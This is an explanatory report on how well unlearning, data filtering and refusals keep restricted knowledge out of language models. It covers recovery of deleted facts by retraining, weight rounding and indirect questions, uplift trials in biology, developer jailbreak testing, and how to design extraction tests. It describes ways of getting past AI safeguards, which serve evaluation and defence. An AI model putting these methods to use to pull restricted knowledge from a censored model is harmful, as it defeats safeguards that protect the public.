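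Stronger unlearning did not stop retraining from recovering deleted knowledge. In one run on the dates, unlearning was so strong that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the deleted dates. Deeb and Roger also tested the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

Invented birthdays were easier to delete than real dates. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is about what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the answers. The model had learned these birthdays in a short extra round of training, and knowledge learned this way may be more superficial. Tests that use invented facts, as many do, could therefore make an unlearning method look better than it is. However, Deeb and Roger had only one such data set.

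A low recovery rate does not prove deletion either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test is also unsuitable for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into pieces that reveal nothing about each other.

### Recovery without retraining

Later work recovered deleted facts without teaching the model anything. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six unlearning methods to the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. They tried three ways to bring the answers back: letting the model choose its words partly at random, repeating the key words of the question, and rounding the weights to a lower precision. Rounding can work because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly, so the original and altered weights round to the same values.

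Gradient ascent is an older deletion method that trains the model against the text to be deleted. Rounding then brought back 77.7% to 85.7% of the forgotten answers to direct questions, depending on the model. Rounding might also explain why the compressed version of Perplexity's model refused topics that the full version discussed.

A tester who tries only one kind of recovery can be badly misled. After a newer method called attention shifting was applied to Qwen3-32B, rounding recovered none of the forgotten answers, while random word choice recovered 90.8% of them.

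### A deleted fact that follows from two others

Deeb and Roger needed facts that were unrelated to one another. Testing whether someone can derive a deleted fact requires closely connected facts, so it needs different questions.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a developer deletes a model's knowledge that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. A user who asks about the summit and then about craters can infer the deleted fact.

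The inference is uncertain because meteorites also leave craters and the model's answer about the summit may be wrong. Suppose the user is 95% sure there is a crater and thinks a mountain with a summit crater has a 90% chance of being a volcano. She should then be at least 85.5% sure that Mount Fuji is a volcano (0.95 × 0.90). A test that counts only strict proofs as leaks would miss this one.

Wei and colleagues therefore score the surrounding facts together with the model's confidence in them. They chose 200 facts for Llama 3 8B to unlearn and 200 for Qwen2.5-7B. For each fact, they searched a public database of over a million facts for chains of up to three links that might lead to it. They asked the model whether each link was true, allowing the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown", and kept the links it affirmed with enough confidence. They then told another model, o4-mini, to rate from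 0 to 5 how strongly the remaining links supported the deleted fact, without using anything else it knew. The forgetting score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so 1 means no support is left and 0 means the support is unchanged.

In one case, a model's answers had become uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. But its answers still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building, and o4-mini could infer the deleted fact from those two answers. The inference is plausible but far from conclusive, since a company can own buildings by many architects.

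The researchers tested 40 combinations of model, method and training format. In most of them, the forgetting score was at least 20% lower when they included the surrounding facts than when they checked only the deleted fact. Many of these percentages mean little because the unlearning had hardly worked. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as a 74% reduction. The gap was smaller, but still present, in the 12 combinations where the score for the deleted fact alone was at least 0.5. Including the surrounding facts lowered those scores by between 2% and 31%, with a median of about 15%.

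Combinations with high scores usually changed the model's other answers too. With surrounding facts included, only two combinations scored above 0.9, and in these the model changed its answers to 39% and 83% of questions about unrelated neighbouring facts. Part of the reason may be that the unlearning used the same yes-or-no format as the test and trained the model to say "yes" less often. Among the combinations that left at least 80% of the neighbouring answers unchanged, the best score was 0.585.

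The ratings by o4-mini agreed closely with those of three doctoral students on a sample of 50 facts. A real user would probably find fewer of the chains than the researchers did, because the researchers used the database to choose which links to ask about. But the user might know of connections that are not in the database.

### Questions that depend on the deleted fact

Qian and colleagues used a different kind of indirect question. One fact in their set is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France. After the model unlearns this fact, they ask it on which continent he held citizenship. To answer "Europe", the model would normally have to recall France without mentioning it. A correct answer therefore suggests that the deleted fact is still in the weights, not that someone could derive it from other facts.

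After the recovery attempts, indirect questions recovered a larger share of the forgotten answers than direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons, a smaller share in 12, and the same share in two. In half of the 40, the gap was more than five percentage points. The largest gap was on Qwen3-32B, where repeating key words recovered 39.9% of the answers to indirect questions and 18.5% of the answers to direct ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and the answers to the two kinds of question may not be equally hard to guess, since there are, for example, far fewer continents than countries.

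The effect of deletion also depended on the type of reasoning a question required, even before any attempt at recovery. The researchers wrote questions for six logical patterns, such as following a chain of facts, eliminating alternatives, or reasoning back from a false consequence. The task vectors method lowered Llama's accuracy on chains by 63.5% but on backward reasoning by only 27.6%. Most earlier tests with indirect questions used only chains, so they would not have shown the smaller drop.

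*GONE*, a benchmark published a few months earlier, found a similar pattern. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used direct questions to unlearn facts from Llama 3 8B, then tested it with other forms of the question. With six of the eight unlearning methods, the model forgot less on multi-step questions than on direct ones. With negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common method that treats the deleted answers as bad examples, the forgetting score was 0.635 for direct questions, 0.406 for multi-step questions, and 0.209 for reversed questions, which give the answer and ask for the subject.

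The researchers' own method scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions but 0.725 on reversed ones. It kept nearly all the unrelated knowledge they measured. Another method, which adds text to the prompt, also scored close to 1 on most question forms, but largely because it refused 71.5% of the time. Its score for unrelated knowledge fell from 0.728 to 0.273.

### Deleting the supporting facts as well

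If a fact follows from others, the developer can try to delete some of those too. In September 2026, Wang, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* on two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with facts from the Harry Potter novels.

In one example, the developer wants to remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model still contains the facts that Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both, so a user can infer the deleted fact through either parent. Deleting one of the two facts about each parent is enough to block both routes. Among the sets of facts that would block every route, the method deletes the one with the lowest total confidence from the model. Suppose the model's confidence is 95% that Arthur is Ron's father, 80% that he is Ginny's, 90% that Molly is Ron's mother, and 85% that she is Ginny's. The method deletes the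 two facts about Ginny, which total 1.65, whereas all four would total 3.50. The model should then no longer be able to identify Ginny's parents, although nobody asked to remove that information.

For each model, Wang and colleagues chose the 100 facts with the most routes leading to them. They compared deleting only these facts, also deleting all the supporting facts they had found, and deleting only the set that took the least effort to delete. The table gives the results for a version of NPO that also trains the model on facts it should keep. Here the forgetting score measures how much confidence the model has lost in the weakest link of each route.

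| Model | What the researchers deleted | Forgetting score | Neighbouring answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Nothing | 0.000 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Target facts only | 0.555 | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts too | 0.947 | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Cheapest set of supporting facts | 0.883 | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nothing | 0.000 | 100% | 81.4% |
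| Gemma 4 31B | Target facts only | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | All supporting facts too | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Cheapest set of supporting facts | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Choosing the links carefully clearly helped. On Qwen, it produced most of the forgetting that deleting everything did, with much less damage. The other four methods did more harm on Qwen, changing between 22% and 26% of the neighbouring answers even with the least damaging set. These figures also understate the loss, because the neighbouring questions leave out the supporting facts, such as who Ginny's parents are.

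A high forgetting score can also come from a broken model. When the researchers used gradient ascent to delete all the supporting facts from Gemma, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but the model kept none of its neighbouring answers and scored zero on the reasoning test.

The method also worked less well on longer lists. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 target facts to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, probably in part because the search misses some routes. On Gemma, it found 1,376 usable routes, compared with 2,794 found using a map of the relations in the novels. A developer who wants to remove a whole field of knowledge would have far more than 200 facts to delete.

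Even a complete search would cover only what the model knows. If the developer deleted knowledge of the canal from the Varley model, a user with a map could still combine it with the old advertisement. This may partly explain why the unlearned Llama in the IIL experiment leaked about as much as the ordinary one.

### Piecing facts together from training text

Developers filter training text to keep a model from ever learning a fact. The remaining documents may still contain hints, and the model might combine them during training without anyone asking it to.

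For *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers tested this by further training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in one case Llama 3, on documents that each held a small piece of evidence. They then asked about the hidden fact without showing the documents again or letting the model reason in writing. There were five tasks:

- identify a city from its distances to other cities;
- estimate how often a coin lands heads from single flips;
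- define an arithmetic function from examples of its inputs and outputs;
- identify two functions from a mixture of their outputs, without any names or labels;
- find the values of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, from whether their sums are odd or even.

In the city task, the documents used labels such as "City 50337" and gave only distances and directions to places at least 2,000 kilometres away. No single document identified the city, but together they pointed to Paris. The researchers hid five cities this way and trained ten copies of GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. When asked directly, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five cities. The models could also use what they had inferred to answer other questions, such as picking out a typical food of the country.

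In the coin task, the models had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. A few flips aren't enough to do this reliably, and the researchers calculated that 90% confidence requires at least 122. The models' absolute accuracy was not high, but the probabilities they assigned gave the right result for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

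Other results were weaker. GPT-3.5 could define simple functions, such as adding 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. It did poorly on the unlabelled mixture, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. This suggests the ability grows with model size, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

Putting the documents in the prompt worked less well than training on them. Given up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden variables. A model that fails to infer something from documents in a prompt may therefore still infer it when trained on them, so testers cannot rely on prompting alone to rule this out. The experiment did not allow the model to reason in writing, and a newer model that does so might well do better in the prompt.

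The researchers doubted that models of the time could do this with dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inferences. Their documents were also far more concentrated than ordinary training text, where a few hints are scattered among millions of irrelevant pages. And GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris was, so it only had to connect a new label to a familiar place. A model with no knowledge of a dangerous procedure would have to work out the procedure itself. The function task is closer to this case, since the models could also learn rules with unusual constants, such as adding 883.

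In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a related ability in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They trained the models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. Then they put examples of a chatbot's replies in the prompt, presented them as the model's own, and asked the model for its name. GPT-4o could infer "Pangolin" from the German replies. Otherwise, both models struggled to name the right chatbot, although they were better at describing its behaviour. For a chatbot that prefers words beginning with a vowel, GPT-4o gave the right name less often after seeing the examples than before.

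Neither study trained a model from scratch on filtered text, so they show that such inference is possible but don't measure how often it would defeat a real filter. O'Brien and colleagues did train on filtered text from scratch, but they mainly tested whether the knowledge was missing and how well the filtering held up under further training. Even their strict filter would have let through a document that contained only one listed term or that hinted at the restricted knowledge in everyday words.

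### Supplying the missing material

Users may not need the model to infer the missing knowledge if they can supply it, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues could use information given in the prompt. This matters more when the model can search for the material itself. A user who pastes in a page has already found it, and the model only helps her understand it or combine it with others, whereas a model with a search tool might find the right pages for her. A low score on questions asked without any documents shows that filtering has kept the knowledge out of the weights, but a developer who plans to give the model a search tool has to test it again with the tool switched on.

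## Does recovered knowledge help people, and do developers test for it?

A user who wants to know where the second Varley factory stood needs nothing more once she learns that it was in Ostby. Other restricted knowledge is useful only to someone who can act on it. Suppose the archive also contains the firm's method for enamelling kettles, and a user gets the correct firing temperature out of the model. To make a kettle, she also has to know what else to ask, such as how to prepare the steel, and notice when an answer is wrong. She also needs a kiln, steel, enamel and enough practice to apply an even coat.

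A multiple-choice test such as WMDP leaves out all of this. It supplies the question, four possible answers and an answer key, and nobody has to make anything. The IIL experiment covered slightly more, because the asking model had to come up with its own simpler questions and interpret the replies, but the researchers still gave it the forbidden question and the four options. Some newer tests describe a laboratory procedure that went wrong, and the test-taker has to find the mistake. These cover more of what an experienced worker knows, but they are still written tests.

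How much these missing steps matter depends on the subject. In cybersecurity, a model with the right tools can carry out most of them itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to break into a widely used browser, with hardly any human input after the first instruction. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. After another 12 hours, it succeeded against the official release. In biology, a person usually still has to do the laboratory work.

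### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with hands-on biology. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked.

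The participants had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and made them choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

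Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three middle tasks, the core sequence, as their main measure. Four people with access to models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the sequence. The difference is too small to be meaningful, since one more success in the model group would have made the counts equal.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

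The clearest sign that the model helped was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%), but the researchers made several such comparisons, so one could have been significant by chance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on this task.

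### How much help the result allows for

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect (a ratio of 1) and a lower chance of success. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

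For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, that estimate would mean about two more completions per hundred people. The upper ends of the intervals are probably the most useful part of the analysis, because they make it unlikely that these models made a rare achievement common among beginners who had eight weeks.

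Completion rates also ignore partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the 22 comparisons are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that the models helped, depending on the task. People who got further in the eight weeks might have finished with more time, but the trial did not test this.

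### Where the participants got stuck

Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions for biology benchmarks, in technical language. A beginner using a model may be unable to phrase a precise question or spot a bad answer, as an expert can, so a benchmark score can overstate how much the model helps beginners.

The trial records partly support this explanation. Participants easily got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but got the materials right about as often.

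A lack of practical skill was another obstacle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the researchers suggest that video may teach people to keep a sample sterile or recognise healthy cells better than text can. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to find them less helpful, while people without models increasingly believed that models would have helped them.

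The participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training beforehand, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether people could obtain the materials. They also separated the tasks, so nobody had to complete them in sequence as a single project. Both choices made the work easier than it would be for somebody working alone. But participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anybody for help, and a determined person could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

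### What the trial leaves open about safeguards

The trial ran with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so filters did not block the participants' questions. Switching off a filter does not undo a model's refusal training, so these were not necessarily helpful-only models. The tasks were also harmless versions of the real tasks, so a model would have less reason to refuse them.

The trial had no group using the same models with their normal filters, so it can't show how much the filters would have reduced the help, or how much a person could have learned by asking only permitted questions. If the models gave beginners little help without filters, the same models with filters would probably not have given them more. But this applies only to the models of that time, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended.

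Later models' higher scores on biology tests don't by themselves show that the models help beginners more. The models of 2025 already beat experts on several benchmarks, yet Hong and colleagues found only a modest benefit. They warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the leading models could do, partly because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

Most earlier public studies had people look up information or write plans, and the few that involved laboratory work were either short or had ten participants or fewer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which covers seven AI developers, describes a planning study by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed.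 The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. This design tests whether people can find the right questions and combine the answers, but not whether they could carry out the plan. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What OpenAI tests

Developers usually publish the results of their own safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, describes separate tests of refusals, capability and jailbreaks.

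OpenAI tested refusals with a fixed set of prompts that other models had written to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. It tested Astra without the filters that protect the public service. Astra refused to give unsafe help in 97.3% of the high-risk biology cases and 91.5% of the cybersecurity cases, compared with 5.8% and 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's scores are low partly because the prompts were designed to defeat models like it, so the gap exaggerates the difference ordinary users would notice. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

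OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several messages. If an attacker gets n attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The pass rate is one minus the usual attack success rate, so it doesn't measure what the attacker has learned from safe answers.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards on its own set of requests. That version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. A reply that did not openly decline still counted as a refusal if a panel of models judged that it gave no real answer. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it noted that the answers that were not refusals varied considerably in how dangerous they were, which a refusal rate does not measure.

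### How refusals distort the capability scores

To assess capability, OpenAI asks whether a model could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known severe biological or chemical threat. It expects laboratory skill, especially skill learned from experience, to be one of the main obstacles. It therefore uses four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compares the scores with thresholds based on experts' answers. The table shows Astra's measured accuracy and what its accuracy would be if every refusal counted as correct.

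| Test | Threshold | As measured | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's score on the tacit-knowledge test is well below the threshold before adjustment and above it afterwards. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the adjustment added 16 that it had refused or only partly answered. OpenAI counts these as correct to get an upper limit, while SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. Leaving out these 16 would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. A reader comparing the two organisations' scores has to check which method each one used.

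OpenAI used a helpful-only model for some harder tests of whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. The helpful-only model did not always score higher than Astra. It scored 0.35 to Astra's 0.40 on predicting how changes to a human protein affect its function, and 0.45 to Astra's 0.42 on another biology test. A single helpful-only score is therefore only a rough guide to the most a model could do.

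Based on the four tests in the table, OpenAI treats Astra as able to give beginners meaningful help. It calls this a precaution and says further laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason to take that caveat seriously, because the models in it also did well on questions about laboratory work.

### Universal jailbreaks and permitted questions

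OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. It retried known attacks, varied them systematically, and ran automated searches for new ones. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU hours. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with software attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them.

Four private companies also tried to break the safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer had blocked each attempt. To rate a jailbreak, OpenAI first checks how much forbidden behaviour it unlocks, and then how much ability the model loses, which is known as the jailbreak tax. OpenAI therefore does not treat every bypassed refusal as equally serious. None of the four companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

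OpenAI recognises that attackers may not need a jailbreak. The cyber threats it describes include a user who combines "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools into a harmful workflow". In biology, it expects attackers to probe persistently for information that has both peaceful and harmful uses. It worries less about any single reply because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, specific help with a series of problems.

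As with its earlier models, OpenAI responds by monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. Its filter also blocks some laboratory help that the model's training would allow, and Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards use information from several conversations.

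The card's sections on jailbreaks and severe risks do not appear to include a test of how much somebody learns from many permitted answers. OpenAI may still have done one. It keeps a longer internal report on its safeguards, which contains details that it considers unsuitable for publication.

### Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic also reports capability and safeguards separately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first assesses what the model can do, then describes how its safeguards were tested, including with new and harder tests.

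Anthropic later offered one model in two versions. According to the system card for *Claude Fable 5*, that version is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers could use the two versions to compare what a person learns with and without the safeguards.

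MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, written by outside reviewers, explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's biological risk assessments therefore now concentrate on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The reviewers want Anthropic to run more evaluations with people and to work with outside organisations on new tests.

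This assessment of what beginners could do is much more worrying than the 2025 trial alone would support. The two are compatible, because the models are newer and a developer may reasonably assume a dangerous ability before anyone has demonstrated it in a laboratory. But assuming the ability does not measure how much a model helps.

Developers can also draw on government guidance from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan for testing safeguards. AISI also provides a template of questions for developers, and hopes both will help standardise how they test safeguards and present the results. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, which shows how a developer could use such tests to argue that a system is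 safe enough to release.

The institute defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that prevent users from "eliciting harmful information or actions". Whether the definition covers inference depends on how a developer reads it. The user who asked the Varley model about a railway siding and a flood elicited two harmless facts, then inferred the harmful information by combining them.

### Why the two scores do not add up

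Combining a model's capability score with its refusal rate may not reliably estimate what a user could extract from it. Suppose the helpful-only version of the Varley model answers 90 of 100 questions about the archive correctly, and the public version refuses 90 of the same questions. A developer might estimate that users could get correct answers to 90% of the remaining ten, or nine questions.

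That calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on the ten questions as on the whole set. The correct formula for direct questions is

share of questions answered correctly = share answered × accuracy on the answered questions.

The capability score gives the accuracy on all 100 questions, which may be quite different from the accuracy on the ten that the public version answers. Users could get anywhere from zero to ten correct answers, depending on which ten it answers.

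The mismatch is greater for Astra because its published scores come from different questions and different versions of the system. OpenAI measured resistance to jailbreaks with one set of prompts and capability with others. It turned off the filters for its own jailbreak prompts, while SecureBio measured refusals with safeguards on, so multiplying any two of these figures would not describe anything a user could experience.

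Even with matching questions, the two scores would leave out anything a user learns by asking other questions. Imagine two Varley models that know the same 90 answers and refuse the same 90 questions, so their capability scores and refusal rates are identical. One was also trained on the firm's old advertisements, job notices and weather reports and will discuss them freely, so a patient user could work out 40 of the restricted facts. The other was not trained on them, and the same user could work out only two.

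A user may be able to extract more than the capability score measures. For example, a helpful-only version that never learned where the second factory stood will get a question about its location wrong, but a user may still work out the town from the model's answer about the canal wharf.

The separate scores are still useful, but a model that scores high on both could leak a little or a lot. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-5 still gave real help through separate questions, and Astra's high refusal rate does not show whether it gives less.

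## How should a test for knowledge extraction be built?

To find out how much a censored model leaks, a tester has to let someone question it and then measure what that person learned. Published guidance covers many of the steps, including reporting safety tests, analysing scores and running trials with people. The Varley archive is a convenient subject for working through these steps because whoever holds it can look up every answer.

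### The restricted facts and the person asking

The tester starts by listing the restricted knowledge as facts that someone can mark right or wrong. The list might include "the second factory was in Ostby", but not "the history of Varley & Sons", which is too vague to mark. For a method, such as the firm's way of enamelling kettles, the list also has to cover the order of the steps, because someone who learned every temperature but not the order still couldn't enamel a kettle.

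The tester then describes who is asking. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. A report should name the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the abilities that would make it possible. In their invented example, the attacker is a small group whose members have no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000.

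An extraction test should specify how many questions the asker may put, whether she can spread them over several conversations or accounts, which tools she has and how good a model she can run herself, because each of these affects the result. Known cases of misuse can help in choosing these conditions. Brown and colleagues cite a report on fraudulent job applicants who used language models for each step of recruitment, such as writing cover letters and answering interview questions, and whose individual requests looked ordinary.

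Suppose the Varley tester chooses to simulate an outsider who knows nothing about the firm. The outsider can search the web, run a small open model, and ask the Varley model 20 questions about each fact, with every question in a new conversation. A small open model plays the outsider as the asking model.

The tester should also explain why this asker is a fair match for the people the developer is worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers on a similar point and gave one of them 50%. That developer had listed suitable ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as fine-tuning and giving it tools, but had not linked them to what attackers would do.

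### Questions with known answers

The Varley test has 200 questions with four options each. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models fail, censored models refuse and helpful-only models can answer. This selection suits comparing attacks. A tester who wants to know how much of the archive leaks should draw facts at random from the whole list, because a result for unusually hard questions may not hold for the rest. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also assumes random sampling when he calculates margins of error, treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger set that nobody has written down.

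Someone other than the question's author should use the archive to answer each question without seeing the key, and the tester should drop any question where that person's answer disagrees with the author's. In McCaslin and colleagues' model example, two microbiologists write the marking scheme, two others check it independently, and the testers discard five disputed questions. Such care is expensive; Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the early version of WMDP, or about $48 per question.

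The questions should cover every topic on the list, and the tester should report results by topic as well as overall. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 52 models refused 398 dangerous biology questions. For each of the four models that refused most often, the same topic accounted for 42% to 45% of the questions it should have refused but answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic. Reporting only the four models' overall refusal rates, about 95%, would have hidden this.

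A tester can mark multiple-choice answers with four options without a judge, but the options themselves may help the asking model. To check this, the tester can also ask for some of the answers without options, which a judge then has to mark. People should label a random sample of these answers from each part of the experiment, without knowing which part each came from. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system, because its errors may differ between systems.

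If the judge passes a share TPR of correct answers and a share FPR of wrong ones, the tester can estimate the true accuracy from the observed accuracy:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, an observed accuracy of 58% corresponds to a true accuracy of 60%, and an observed 31% corresponds to about 26%. The true difference is therefore 34 points, rather than the observed 27. A judge with constant error rates thus understates leakage, while one whose error rates vary can understate or overstate it.

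### The comparison arms

A score obtained with the censored model's help means little unless the tester knows what the asker would have scored without it. Medical trials compare groups, known as arms, that differ in only one respect, and an extraction test can do the same. In the Varley test, the same asking model answers the same 200 questions in each of five arms. The accuracies are invented.

| Arm | What the asking model can use | Correct answers | What the arm helps to rule out |
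|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Its own knowledge | 52 (26%) | The asking model already knew the facts |
| Web search | A search engine | 62 (31%) | The facts were easy to find elsewhere |
| Placebo | A search engine and irrelevant replies | 64 (32%) | The procedure itself improved the answers |
| Censored model | A search engine and the Varley model | 116 (58%) | Refusing direct questions kept the facts secret |
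| Helpful-only model | A search engine and the Varley model without refusal training or filters | 160 (80%) | A low score only reflected what the Varley model didn't know |

The asking model keeps the search engine when it consults the Varley model, because a real asker could use both. Without the search engine, the test would only compare one source of help with the other.

The search engine must not give access to other chatbots or to AI summaries. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists a similar problem in trials with people, where members of the comparison group use a model without permission. This shrinks the difference between the groups, so the model seems to help less than it does.

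For the placebo, the tester answers the asking model's questions with text about a different kettle maker, about as long as the Varley model's replies. The asking model still plans questions, reads replies and reconsiders its answer, but it receives no relevant information. This arm reached 32%, so the procedure explains almost none of the apparent leakage. If it had reached 45%, the procedure would have explained 14 of the 27 points. Replies about other parts of the Varley archive would make a poor placebo because they might contain clues.

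The helpful-only model shows how much the asking model could have learned if the Varley model had withheld nothing. It should answer the same 20 questions, rather than only the forbidden one, because the asking model may be able to infer facts that the helpful-only model cannot state. The 80% is only an estimate of the ceiling, because a stronger asking model might do better with the same helpful-only model, and the training that removes refusals can lower a model's ability.

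Tests on subjects such as biology should include a further arm that uses the best models anyone can download, because an attacker who can get correct answers from an open model gains nothing by extracting them from a censored one. In Marshall and colleagues' test, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a substantive answer to 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, though they didn't check whether the answers were correct. The Varley test doesn't need this arm, because no other model has seen the archive.

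The tester should run all the arms during the same few days, in mixed order, and record the exact version of every model. Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four commercial models a few weeks later, with the same questions and marking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8's rate stayed the same. If a tester ran the web-search arm in May and the censored-model arm in July, the asker might face a different safeguard from the one the developer meant to test.

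### How much the Varley model leaked

The misuse uplift is the score in the censored-model arm minus the score in the web-search arm, 58% − 31% = 27 percentage points, or 54 questions. With the helpful-only model, the asking model scored 49 points higher than with web search, or 98 questions. The censored model therefore provided 54/98, or about 55%, of the uplift that the helpful-only model did.

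The uplift measures how much more the asker knows, and the 55% is also useful because it measures how well the safeguard worked. If the helpful-only model had reached only 60%, the same 27-point uplift would have been 93% of what the asker could recover, and the safeguard would have done almost nothing.

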